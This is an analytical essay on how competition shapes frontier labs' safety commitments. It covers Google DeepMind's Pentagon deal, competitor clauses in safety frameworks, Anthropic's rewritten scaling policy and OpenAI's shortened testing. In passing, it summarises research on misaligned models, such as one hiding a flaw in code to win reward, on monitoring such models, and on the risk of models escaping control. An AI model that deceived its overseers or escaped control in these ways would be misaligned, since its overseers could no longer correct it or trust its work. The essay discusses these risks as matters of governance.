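After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business. Google had its own chatbots but had kept them from the public, partly because they made things up and could be offensive. In January 2023 the New York Times described an internal presentation that proposed to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept when releasing AI, and to speed up the reviews products had to pass. Google opened a chatbot, Bard, to the public two months later.

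Google's response to ChatGPT is some of the most direct evidence that competition weakens safety effort, because Google's legal form and chief executive stayed the same while the competition changed within weeks. But ChatGPT also showed Google that people would put up with a chatbot's mistakes, so its managers may simply have learned that they had been too cautious. The reviews also dealt mainly with false or offensive answers, not catastrophic risks.

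In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, to form Google DeepMind under Hassabis. Google made Brain's co-founder Jeff Dean chief scientist and put him in charge of a series of powerful models, which became Gemini. DeepMind, which had been a research lab that occasionally helped with products, now built the technology on which Google's most important products would depend. Google later moved the Gemini app team into the lab, and Google's *The AI opportunity* gave "fast deployment" of new models as one reason.

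### The weapons pledge

Google made its best-known promise about the use of its AI in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*).

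Google (2025) said its approach had evolved because AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people. Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, announced the change and also cited a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win. They were referring more to competition between countries than between labs. Still, Hassabis had once made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind, and now he cited competition as a reason to drop a similar promise.

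In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reconsider. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June after months of trying to change the company's mind. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported the departure of the research engineer Sofia Liguori in October. Some of DeepMind's London staff began trying to form a union. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service.

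The essay *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* treats the deal as a breach of the condition on which Hassabis sold DeepMind. The deal may violate the intent of that condition, but outsiders cannot tell whether the condition still bound Google, because the contract is private and Gemini comes from a lab that merged DeepMind with a team Google already owned.

DeepMind's staff had much less power than OpenAI's did in 2023. Over 90% of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, whereas 580 people are well under 1% of Google's workforce. But legal form doesn't explain the contract well. Nolan notes that OpenAI and xAI signed similar deals, so a lab under a charity and two labs inside commercial companies did much the same thing. Only Anthropic refused, and it did so before its trust had appointed a majority of the board.

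### Safety research at DeepMind

DeepMind has done research on AI safety for most of its history, and its fullest plan appeared in April 2025. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide the severe risks of AGI into four kinds:

- Misuse: a person deliberately uses the AI to cause harm.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly does something its developers didn't want.
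- Mistakes: the AI causes harm without realising it.
- Structural risks: harm comes from the way many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and no single one of them could have prevented it.

The plan concentrates on the first two. To prevent misuse, a lab should find out early whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a weapon. If the model does, the lab should protect it from theft, restrict who can use it, watch for suspicious requests and train it to refuse them.

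Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model to have the right goals. This gets harder as models improve, because people can't reliably judge work they don't understand. If a model hid a flaw in a 50,000-line program, a human reviewer would probably miss it and reward the model for good work. Under "amplified oversight", a second AI helps the reviewer. For instance, it might argue that the program is unsafe while the first AI defends it, so that the reviewer only has to judge the argument.

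The other line of defence is meant for cases where this training has failed. The lab treats the model as a possibly hostile employee, limits what it can reach, and has people or other AI systems monitor what it does. DeepMind's researchers also work on interpretability, which means studying a model's internal workings to find out why it behaves as it does. They hope eventually to combine this evidence into a "safety case", a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough to use.

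A race between labs would count as a structural risk, so the plan largely leaves out the problem that competition creates. It is also a research agenda rather than a safety commitment, and doesn't oblige Google to spend a certain amount or to delay a model if the research falls behind. In the dispute over the Pentagon, DeepMind lost Turner, who was one of the plan's main contributors and was needed to carry it out.

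Google has also restricted what its researchers can publish or say. In April 2025, current and former staff told the Financial Times that DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and that it was reluctant to publish results that made Gemini look worse than rival models. A delay can be good for safety if it keeps dangerous methods from spreading. Holding back unflattering results is harder to defend, because outsiders depend on labs to disclose their models' weaknesses.

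Many DeepMind employees also signed contracts that forbid them to criticise the company, according to a Washington Post investigation described in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). Dozens joined an internal discussion about the clause, and one said its purpose was "to basically intimidate people" even if a court wouldn't enforce it. Google answered that it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has already changed the contracts for new employees, according to *Google DeepMind* (Radar Digital, 2026). Staff want it to change the old contracts too.

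### Who can stop a Gemini release

Google has several layers of internal review. Google (2026) says that experts check each AI launch against the company's standards. In 2025 DeepMind also had a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by its chief operating officer, and an AGI Safety Council, led by Legg, which recommended precautions against the most serious risks. Outsiders have a smaller role. Google wrote in a transparency report for the OECD that it "may" bring in additional external evaluators if it needs their expertise.

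Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, made the promise most clearly in July 2026. If a model reached a critical level of capability and Google lacked suitable protections, "we would not be launching", King said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). King added that no model had yet reached that level, so Google hadn't had to withhold one to keep the promise.

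About six weeks later, news broke that Google was moving a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that the team would join the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that they worried about losing access.

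Google itself had argued for keeping such teams close to the lab. When it moved other responsibility staff into DeepMind in 2024, Google's *Building for our AI future* said they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". A team outside the lab could in principle be more independent of the people building Gemini, but that advantage is doubtful if its new managers are responsible for the company's relations with governments.

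If reviewers find a serious danger in a new Gemini model two weeks before its release and the head of the lab wants to go ahead, the reviewers can take the dispute to Pichai, whose decision is final unless Alphabet's board steps in. The reviewers all work for Google, and none has a veto like that of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

Sergey Brin, who with Larry Page holds about half of Alphabet's votes, came out of retirement to work on Gemini. In an early 2025 memo, he urged staff to work 60 hours a week, saying the race to AGI was in its final stage, and complained that Google kept building "nanny products" full of filters. A reviewer who wants stronger safeguards has little reason to expect Brin's support against the lab's managers.

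### A rich parent and a threatened business

The best argument for DeepMind's position is that it never has to raise money. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), in which Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, makes a version of this argument, says the sale to Google gave DeepMind a parent that "prints cash", which OpenAI and Anthropic still lack. OpenAI removed its profit caps partly because investors demanded it. DeepMind could spend years on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis and John Jumper a share of a Nobel Prize, while Google covered its losses. Google's money can also pay for safety research that won't earn anything for a decade.

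Google can also survive falling behind for a time. Micah Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, told Nolan that having the best models was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do well without them because it also owns chips, data centres and popular products. In Gan's model, labs accept a delay more readily when the prize for winning is a smaller share of their value.

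Google missed three release dates for its Gemini 3.5 Pro model in the summer of 2026, and the company carried on. Engineers blamed the delays on Google's failure to prioritize coding, not on safety. The episode therefore shows that Google can withstand a late release, but not that it would choose to delay one for the public's sake.

The opposite argument is that Google has more to lose than a start-up. If people ask a rival's chatbot instead of searching the web, Google loses the advertising revenue that pays for everything else, including DeepMind. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this raises Google's enmity, because a rival's success would leave it worse off than it is now. The code red of 2022, the faster reviews and the merger all fit this argument.

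In August 2026, when Google's models had fallen behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's, Google announced that Hassabis would hand over the daily running of DeepMind and become its chairman (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge without the title of chief executive and reports directly to Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Pichai told staff, "We have to accelerate all this work" (Axios, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*). Three engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research.

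Hassabis said he wanted time to influence what comes next. He had just proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, which suggests he doesn't think labs can manage the risk alone. As chairman he may have more time for that work, but he no longer decides how quickly the lab builds its models.

Jeff Dean left Google on the same day to start Discovery Loop, a PBC that aims to automate scientific research. He said that being outside a public company would leave room for decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest. As a founder, he had reason to praise his new company's legal form, but he had also spent 27 years at Google and knew how it made decisions. Discovery Loop isn't fully independent of Google, since Alphabet is an investor and supplies its computing power, much as Microsoft did for OpenAI.

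The evidence that Google pushes DeepMind to move faster is stronger than the evidence that it patiently funds safety work. Google has repeatedly reorganised the lab and has said publicly that it did so to make the lab faster. It clearly has the money for long-term safety work, and DeepMind's researchers have produced a good deal of it, but Google doesn't publish how much it spends on it. Google took weeks to publish a full safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro after releasing the model in 2025, and the delay was not due to a lack of money.

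### Meta and xAI under their founders

At Google, the founders share power with a professional chief executive. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk run their companies and control most of the votes, so either can change his lab's direction very quickly.

Zuckerberg has reorganized Meta's AI teams more than once. In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI products. In June 2025, after its Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's original AI research lab and thought the industry was pursuing the wrong kind of model, announced his departure in November 2025.

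Meta's policy on releasing models changed too. It had let anyone download its Llama models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued that this was safer because more people could inspect the models, and that it cost Meta little because the company didn't make its money by selling access to AI. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The new division's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 without downloadable weights.

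The new policy is probably safer for the most dangerous capabilities. A company can add safeguards to a model on its own servers or withdraw it, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. However, outside researchers lose the chance to study the model closely. Meta also had commercial reasons to change course, because rivals could build on its free models and it had begun spending far more on AI. Competition seems to have pushed Meta towards a policy that is safer in at least one respect. Meta's legal form stayed the same, and nobody outside the company could stop Zuckerberg from reversing the policy.

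xAI is a more interesting case for legal form, because it changed its form several times in three years. Musk incorporated it in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. State records that CNBC obtained in 2025 show that it had dropped this status by May 2024, when Musk was already suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. It made no public announcement.

| Date | Change in form | Safety practice at about the same time |
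|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | xAI begins as a Nevada benefit corporation | It publishes no safety framework in the next 14 months |
| By May 2024 | It becomes an ordinary corporation | It promises at an AI summit in Seoul that month to publish a framework |
| March 2025 | It merges with the social network X | It misses its own May deadline for a final framework and publishes one in August |
| February 2026 | SpaceX buys it | Weeks earlier, X had restricted Grok's image editing after users made sexualised pictures of real people |

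xAI's safety practice improved on paper after it gave up its benefit status in May 2024, when it made its first detailed safety promises. This suggests that the status had not made xAI more careful. The promises probably came from outside pressure, as 15 other companies made the same ones in Seoul. X introduced the restrictions on Grok after a public outcry and government investigations, and before the sale to SpaceX.

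Benefit status was unlikely to make much difference at xAI anyway, because only shareholders could have enforced it, and xAI's shareholders were Musk and investors who had chosen to back him.

Musk's own beliefs haven't made xAI slow down either. The month he incorporated it, he signed an open letter calling on all labs to stop training the most powerful models for at least six months. He had the votes to make xAI wait, but it released its first model that November.

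## How labs' written safety policies treat competitors

Several labs state in their safety frameworks how far their caution depends on what their rivals do. Labs revise these frameworks every year or so, and anyone can compare the versions to see when a lab added a condition to a promise.

A competitor clause makes a lab's own protections depend on what its rivals do. The main study of these clauses is *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit in London. It looked at the safety frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six had a competitor clause: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

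Meta treats a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this test would keep Meta's model below the threshold if a rival had an equally capable one, though Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies it. Microsoft considers how much a model adds beyond existing tools, including models that anyone can download. Amazon compares its models with existing research and tools, which might include other companies' models.

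### Three frameworks, version by version

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The three labs have issued fifteen versions in total. The current versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Version | What makes the lab halt | What it promises whatever rivals do | What depends on rivals |
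|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (September 2023) | A model is about to reach the next capability level and the required protections aren't ready | Everything, except in an "extreme emergency" | In such an emergency, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments |
| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | The same | If it lowers its protections, to admit the overall risk and press for regulation | All the required protections. Anthropic might lower them if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
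| Anthropic 3.0 to 3.4 (since February 2026) | A very capable model lacks adequate protections, and Anthropic either has a clear lead or has only careful rivals | To keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, publish risk reports and pursue its own safety goals | Stronger protections, and any duty to delay |
| OpenAI, first version (December 2023) | Risk above "medium" after protections stops a release, and risk above "high" stops development | The whole framework | Nothing |
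| OpenAI 2 (since April 2025) | "High" capability stops a release without sufficient safeguards. "Critical" capability stops development until OpenAI has set adequate ones | To announce any lowering of its safeguards and keep them stronger than the rival's | The level of safeguards in any area where a rival has a dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 (May 2024) | A model nears a dangerous capability before protections are ready. Google could also respond with extra tests instead of a halt | The whole framework | Nothing |
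| Google DeepMind 2.0 (February 2025) | An internal body doesn't accept the safety case for a release | Little, since Google said its adoption of the protocols might depend on other organisations | Potentially the whole framework |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 and 3.1 (since September 2025) | An internal body doesn't accept the remaining risk of a release, or of some internal uses | To assess a new frontier model before its first full outside release | How much risk from misuse is acceptable, and how well Google protects a model from theft |

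On 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its safety policy, from July, as current. OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't appear to have replaced their frameworks since July either. When OpenAI (2026) published its legal-compliance framework in May, it described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. It was using the Preparedness Framework in August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The framework's strictest tier could therefore apply to a model that already exists.

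A safety commitment can also be loose without mentioning competitors. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the second version's clearer structure but criticizes OpenAI for not stating how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

The labs haven't moved steadily towards weaker promises. Google DeepMind deleted its most sweeping condition after seven months, though it kept narrower ones. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review, notes that the company also raised the recommended protection against theft for models that criminals or terrorists could misuse in version 3.1. The review describes the new governance section as thin and the framework as still reliant on Google's own judgment.

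### The case for following a careless rival

Competitor clauses rest on an argument about marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a baseline. Labs often use a world without AI or their own previous model as the baseline, which Williams and colleagues think is usually sensible. Competitor clauses instead use rivals' models as the baseline.

Suppose a rival has released a model that will help anyone make a pathogen, and 100 people want to try. If all 100 can get the help they want from the rival, another lab with an equally capable model protects nobody by blocking such requests. It still has to build and run the filter, and it annoys biology students when the filter blocks their innocent questions.

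Anthropic gave this reason in version 2 of its policy, saying that its contribution to the risk would be "small" in such a case. OpenAI says that a rival's unprotected model would limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. Williams and colleagues find the reasoning intuitive. They suspect that labs also want to avoid falling behind competitors that spend less on safety, but none of the frameworks they read gave that as a reason.

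This reasoning about rivals is rare in other industries. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers. The nearest parallel they found is research on viruses, where one more laboratory may add little risk if many already handle the same virus, but governments regulate those laboratories strictly. European guidance for AI developers seems to let labs consider openly available models when deciding how well to guard their own against theft, but is less clear about whether they can do so for other protections.

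### Where the argument breaks down

A lab that wants to use a competitor clause has to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own and less well protected. Labs struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it still hadn't determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for stronger protections, so it applied them as a precaution. It would know far less about a rival's model, since companies may exaggerate their models' abilities in public and keep some of their protections secret. A lab under pressure to save money also has a motive to overrate the rival's model and underrate the rival's filters.

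Attackers may not behave as the argument assumes either. Suppose only 60 of the 100 would-be attackers know about the rival's unprotected model, and the other 40 would use the better-known lab's chatbot. If each has a 1% chance of succeeding with AI's help and no chance without it, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.6 if the better-known lab keeps its filter and 1.0 if it drops the filter, an increase of two-thirds. Some attackers might also succeed by combining two models with different strengths, when neither would have been enough alone.

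The argument fails more completely for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of people exposed. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in a million, it will harm about 100 people for every 100 million users, regardless of how many people a rival's chatbot has already harmed. The risk of losing control of an AI system also adds up. If one badly protected model has a 1% chance of escaping control, there is a nearly 2% chance that at least one of two such models will escape, assuming their risks are independent, and escaped models might help each other.

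Google DeepMind's current framework partly reflects this distinction. It includes rivals' models in its list of factors for deciding whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, but not in the corresponding list for models that could automate AI research or undermine human control. In both cases, however, Google can consider rivals' practices when deciding how well to protect a model from theft.

Small increases can also add up. If five labs each raise the total risk by 10%, each judging that too little to matter, the total ends up 61% higher. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several of the labs belong to, has warned about this "risk creep".

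Safety standards could decline faster if one lab abandons its protections and the rest follow. OpenAI tried to prevent this by promising to stay more protective than the rival it was responding to. That would keep OpenAI from becoming the least careful lab, but it wouldn't protect the industry's general standard, because if every lab adopted the same rule, the others could all end up only slightly more careful than the least careful one.

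Williams and colleagues add a legal objection. A lab that lowered its protections because a rival had done so might still be liable for the resulting harm, and its earlier protections would be evidence that it knew about the danger. A similar problem arises if a man works in five asbestos mines and exposure in any two is enough to make him ill. Each owner can say that the man would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some countries would still hold every owner liable.

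### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. The 2024 and 2025 versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* both open with that commitment. Most readers took it to mean that Anthropic would pause if its protections weren't ready, although by then a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower the requirements if a rival didn't meet them.

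On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed its safety policy's threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk that its models would pursue goals of their own. Anthropic had already begun reporting on that risk voluntarily. Two weeks after the announcement, it published version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped both the threshold and this requirement.

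*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, compares the old and new policies. The most important thing Anthropic removed was the language that implied a pause. It also stopped specifying protections two capability levels ahead, because it now considered such lists too rigid, and dropped radiological and nuclear risks without explanation. Anthropic had previously planned to protect future models against theft by governments, a standard known as RAND Security Level 4. It now recommends that standard for the whole industry, but wouldn't necessarily follow it alone.

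In return, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and the most dangerous ones it uses internally. The reports must explain why it went ahead, even if it considers the industry's overall risk too high. It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it doesn't regard as hard commitments. Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one roadmap goal almost three months early, in October 2026, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological-weapons filters.

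An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still delay a model because of what it knows about rivals. It applies to AI that could automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams:

| What Anthropic knows | What it has promised |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong argument that it has the catastrophic risk under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
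| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those rivals' protections, and delay until it can |
| At least one of those rivals can't | Nothing that requires a delay |
| It can't tell | To use its best judgment |

If a rival introduces a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

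The reversal of the default matters more than any single deletion. Under version 2, Anthropic started with strong protections and needed a reason to lower them, but under version 3 it starts with weaker ones and has to raise them only if it has evidence about its rivals. Labs usually lack good evidence about each other, so the default will often apply. When Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, version 2 would have required it to stay cautious, but version 3 gives it no clear duty to delay.

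### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason for giving up the promise was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, they would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Anthropic said this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for, so it acted before any particular rival had forced it to choose.

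Anthropic claimed that its caution could make the world less safe, which is a stronger claim than the marginal-risk argument that a lab's caution would do little good. Whether it is true depends on how much Anthropic's research and example benefit everyone else, which mathematical models of a race mostly leave out. The claim is also convenient for a company that wants to stay ahead, and an outsider would find it hard to test.

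Anthropic had another reason to rewrite its policy that had less to do with rivals. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could bring enormous burdens or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit it. The difficult decision about Opus 4.6 makes this worry plausible. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that the highest security standard, Level 5, isn't currently achievable. If he is right, at least some of the old policy's goals might have been unachievable even without competition.

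### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, and that keeping it would have been a credible warning that the danger was serious. A report in which Anthropic admits to a high risk and justifies going ahead would get much less attention.

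They became more positive on closer study. Anthropic could have kept the promise and honoured it, but by its own account it would have fallen behind. It could also have kept the promise and relied on the footnote whenever it might have to pause, but that would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. They preferred that Anthropic drop the promise and explain why. They had never thought a pause was likely anyway.

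Their remaining criticism is that Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone else, such as a minimum budget or number of staff for its safety goals, or a requirement that its board approve the release of especially capable models. They also say that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation, and that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself.

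Williams and Freund worried that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Less than two months later, Google DeepMind released the next version of its policy, which doesn't support this worry because it recommended stronger protection against theft. But the new version kept its competitor clauses, and one revision is weak evidence.

Anthropic's chief executive believes that imitation mostly spreads good practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which rivals copy them to attract staff. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Eleven other companies adopted frameworks after Anthropic published its own. Some of them also adopted competitor clauses soon after Anthropic broadened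 its clause, so labs may copy exceptions as readily as promises.

### The new policy meets its threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated research in its revised policy. The threshold has two alternative tests, and the relevant one is whether AI progress is running at double its normal pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the announcement in an amendment to Anthropic's prospectus dated 10 November. Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had said it didn't think its newest released model met the threshold.

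METR, the non-profit evaluator, had already examined the question with access to confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

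Under the new policy, Anthropic must pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all its important AI development, and improve its tests of Claude's behaviour. It doesn't have to meet the tougher standard it recommends for the industry, which includes showing that even a government couldn't steal a model or use it to cause a catastrophe. It is also unlikely to have to delay, because it would struggle to find either clear evidence that OpenAI won't soon build a similar model or strong evidence that every rival close to building one has the risks under control.

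Competition also makes such evidence scarce. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), before METR published its findings, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, since publishing the details might have sped up the race. But if every lab does the same, no lab can confirm that its rivals are careful, and the promises in Anthropic's appendix that depend on such evidence will rarely apply.

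### The November statement and the pause on releases

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of prominent critics released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Their central charge, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause unilaterally. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) traces the criticism to the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that Tegmark chairs. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according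 to the newsletter *AISN #86* (2026).

The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably didn't all have the same objection. The number of signatures is good evidence that Anthropic lost trust because of the rewrite, as Williams and Freund had feared, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic became less careful. There is still a real tension behind the charge of racing, because Anthropic wants both to stay at the frontier and to slow the industry down.

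Twelve days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its policy no longer required this, but Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. So a lab that removes a promise may still do what it promised.

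However, a pause on releases is much weaker than the old promise, which also covered training. Amodei wants development to slow down but still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". The critics mainly fear that Anthropic will use its models internally to build better ones, which it can do without releasing anything. The pause had also done Anthropic little harm by early December, since it had released its newest models only a few weeks before. Nothing in the policy prevents Anthropic from ending the pause when a rival catches up.

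### How much the wording proves

Anthropic itself said that competition affected its promises, which is unusually direct evidence rather than an inference from market conditions. In 2025 the labs defended their competitor clauses by arguing that lower protections might add little risk. In 2026 Anthropic was franker, saying that it might fall behind if it kept its promise.

A company's stated reasons can still mislead, because blaming reckless rivals is more flattering than admitting that a protection is expensive or that nobody knows how to build it. Anthropic gave some reasons of each kind, and readers can't tell from the text how much of the promise it would have kept if it had had no rivals.

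These documents also do not show how much actual protection fell. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and weakened only its plans for future ones, so the loss depends on what it would have done under the old promise when a pause became necessary. The promise gave the public little beyond false reassurance if Anthropic would have relied on the footnote and carried on, but the loss could be large if fear of a scandal would have made it stop even once.

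Legal form doesn't predict which labs have competitor clauses. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation with a trust, adopted a broad one in October 2024, before any of the ordinary companies. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon followed in February 2025, and OpenAI in April, when a non-profit still controlled it. Williams and colleagues didn't list xAI among the six labs with such clauses, although it had published a framework and had no mission that outsiders could enforce.

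Legal form might have more to do with the conditions that labs attached. Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained their clauses in any detail, and both promised to be open about the risk if they lowered their protections. These practices could equally come from their founders. One condition does depend on Anthropic's unusual structure. If an argument about rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trustees must approve the risk report that contains it. That gives the trustees something close to a veto. But Anthropic doesn't publish a risk report with every release, so their approval could come after a model is in use, and the board need only consult them before rewriting the rule.

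## Safety testing, staffing and disclosure in practice

A lab can publish a strict safety framework and still rush the tests the framework requires. Employees are most likely to notice, but most who talk to journalists do so anonymously and know only their own part of the company. Researchers who score the labs can compare them, but must rely mainly on what the labs choose to publish.

### One week to test GPT-4o

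OpenAI's first big chance to use its Preparedness Framework came with GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024. Three people familiar with the launch told the Washington Post that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry the tests for catastrophic risks, because OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch date. The testers completed the tests in one week, despite complaints from employees. One of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process." According to the article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

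A member of the team responsible for the tests, who also spoke anonymously, said that a week had been enough, although the timing was "squeezed". This person had agreed with Mira Murati and other leaders in April that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team began rehearsing a few weeks before the launch and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators ready in different cities. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" but admitted that the launch had been stressful, and promised more time in future.

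Both sides agree that the tests took a week but disagree about whether that was enough. The employees expected GPT-4o to pass, so they weren't complaining that OpenAI had released a model they thought was dangerous. The fallback plan was sensible, because a bad result wouldn't have forced OpenAI to choose between missing its date and releasing an unsafe model. But the plan also shows how firmly the leaders had fixed the date.

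In other, longer tests, more than 100 outsiders tried to make the model misbehave from early March to late June, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*. Some of this testing therefore took place after the model's public release. That may have been reasonable, since OpenAI had held back some multimedia features at launch to keep working on their safety.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. Competition could well explain why the launch date was so firm, but that is an inference from the timing.

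### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its most powerful models from months to days. OpenAI had allowed six months for testing GPT-4. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter and described tests that had become less thorough and less well resourced, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought OpenAI should be getting "more cautious, not less".

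OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That could explain some of the difference, since a computer can put thousands of dangerous questions to a model overnight. A small update to an existing model may also need less testing than GPT-4 did. Other tests are hard to speed up. For example, to find out whether a model helps untrained people with laboratory work, researchers have to recruit people and watch them try.

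The number of days is therefore a poor measure of safety effort. The hours of expert work and the computing power that OpenAI spent on testing each model would be a better one, but the company doesn't publish either. The press reports linked the shorter tests to competition with Google, Meta and xAI. The testers' complaints make that plausible, though automation improved over the same period and would also have shortened the tests.

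### The promise of 20% of computing power

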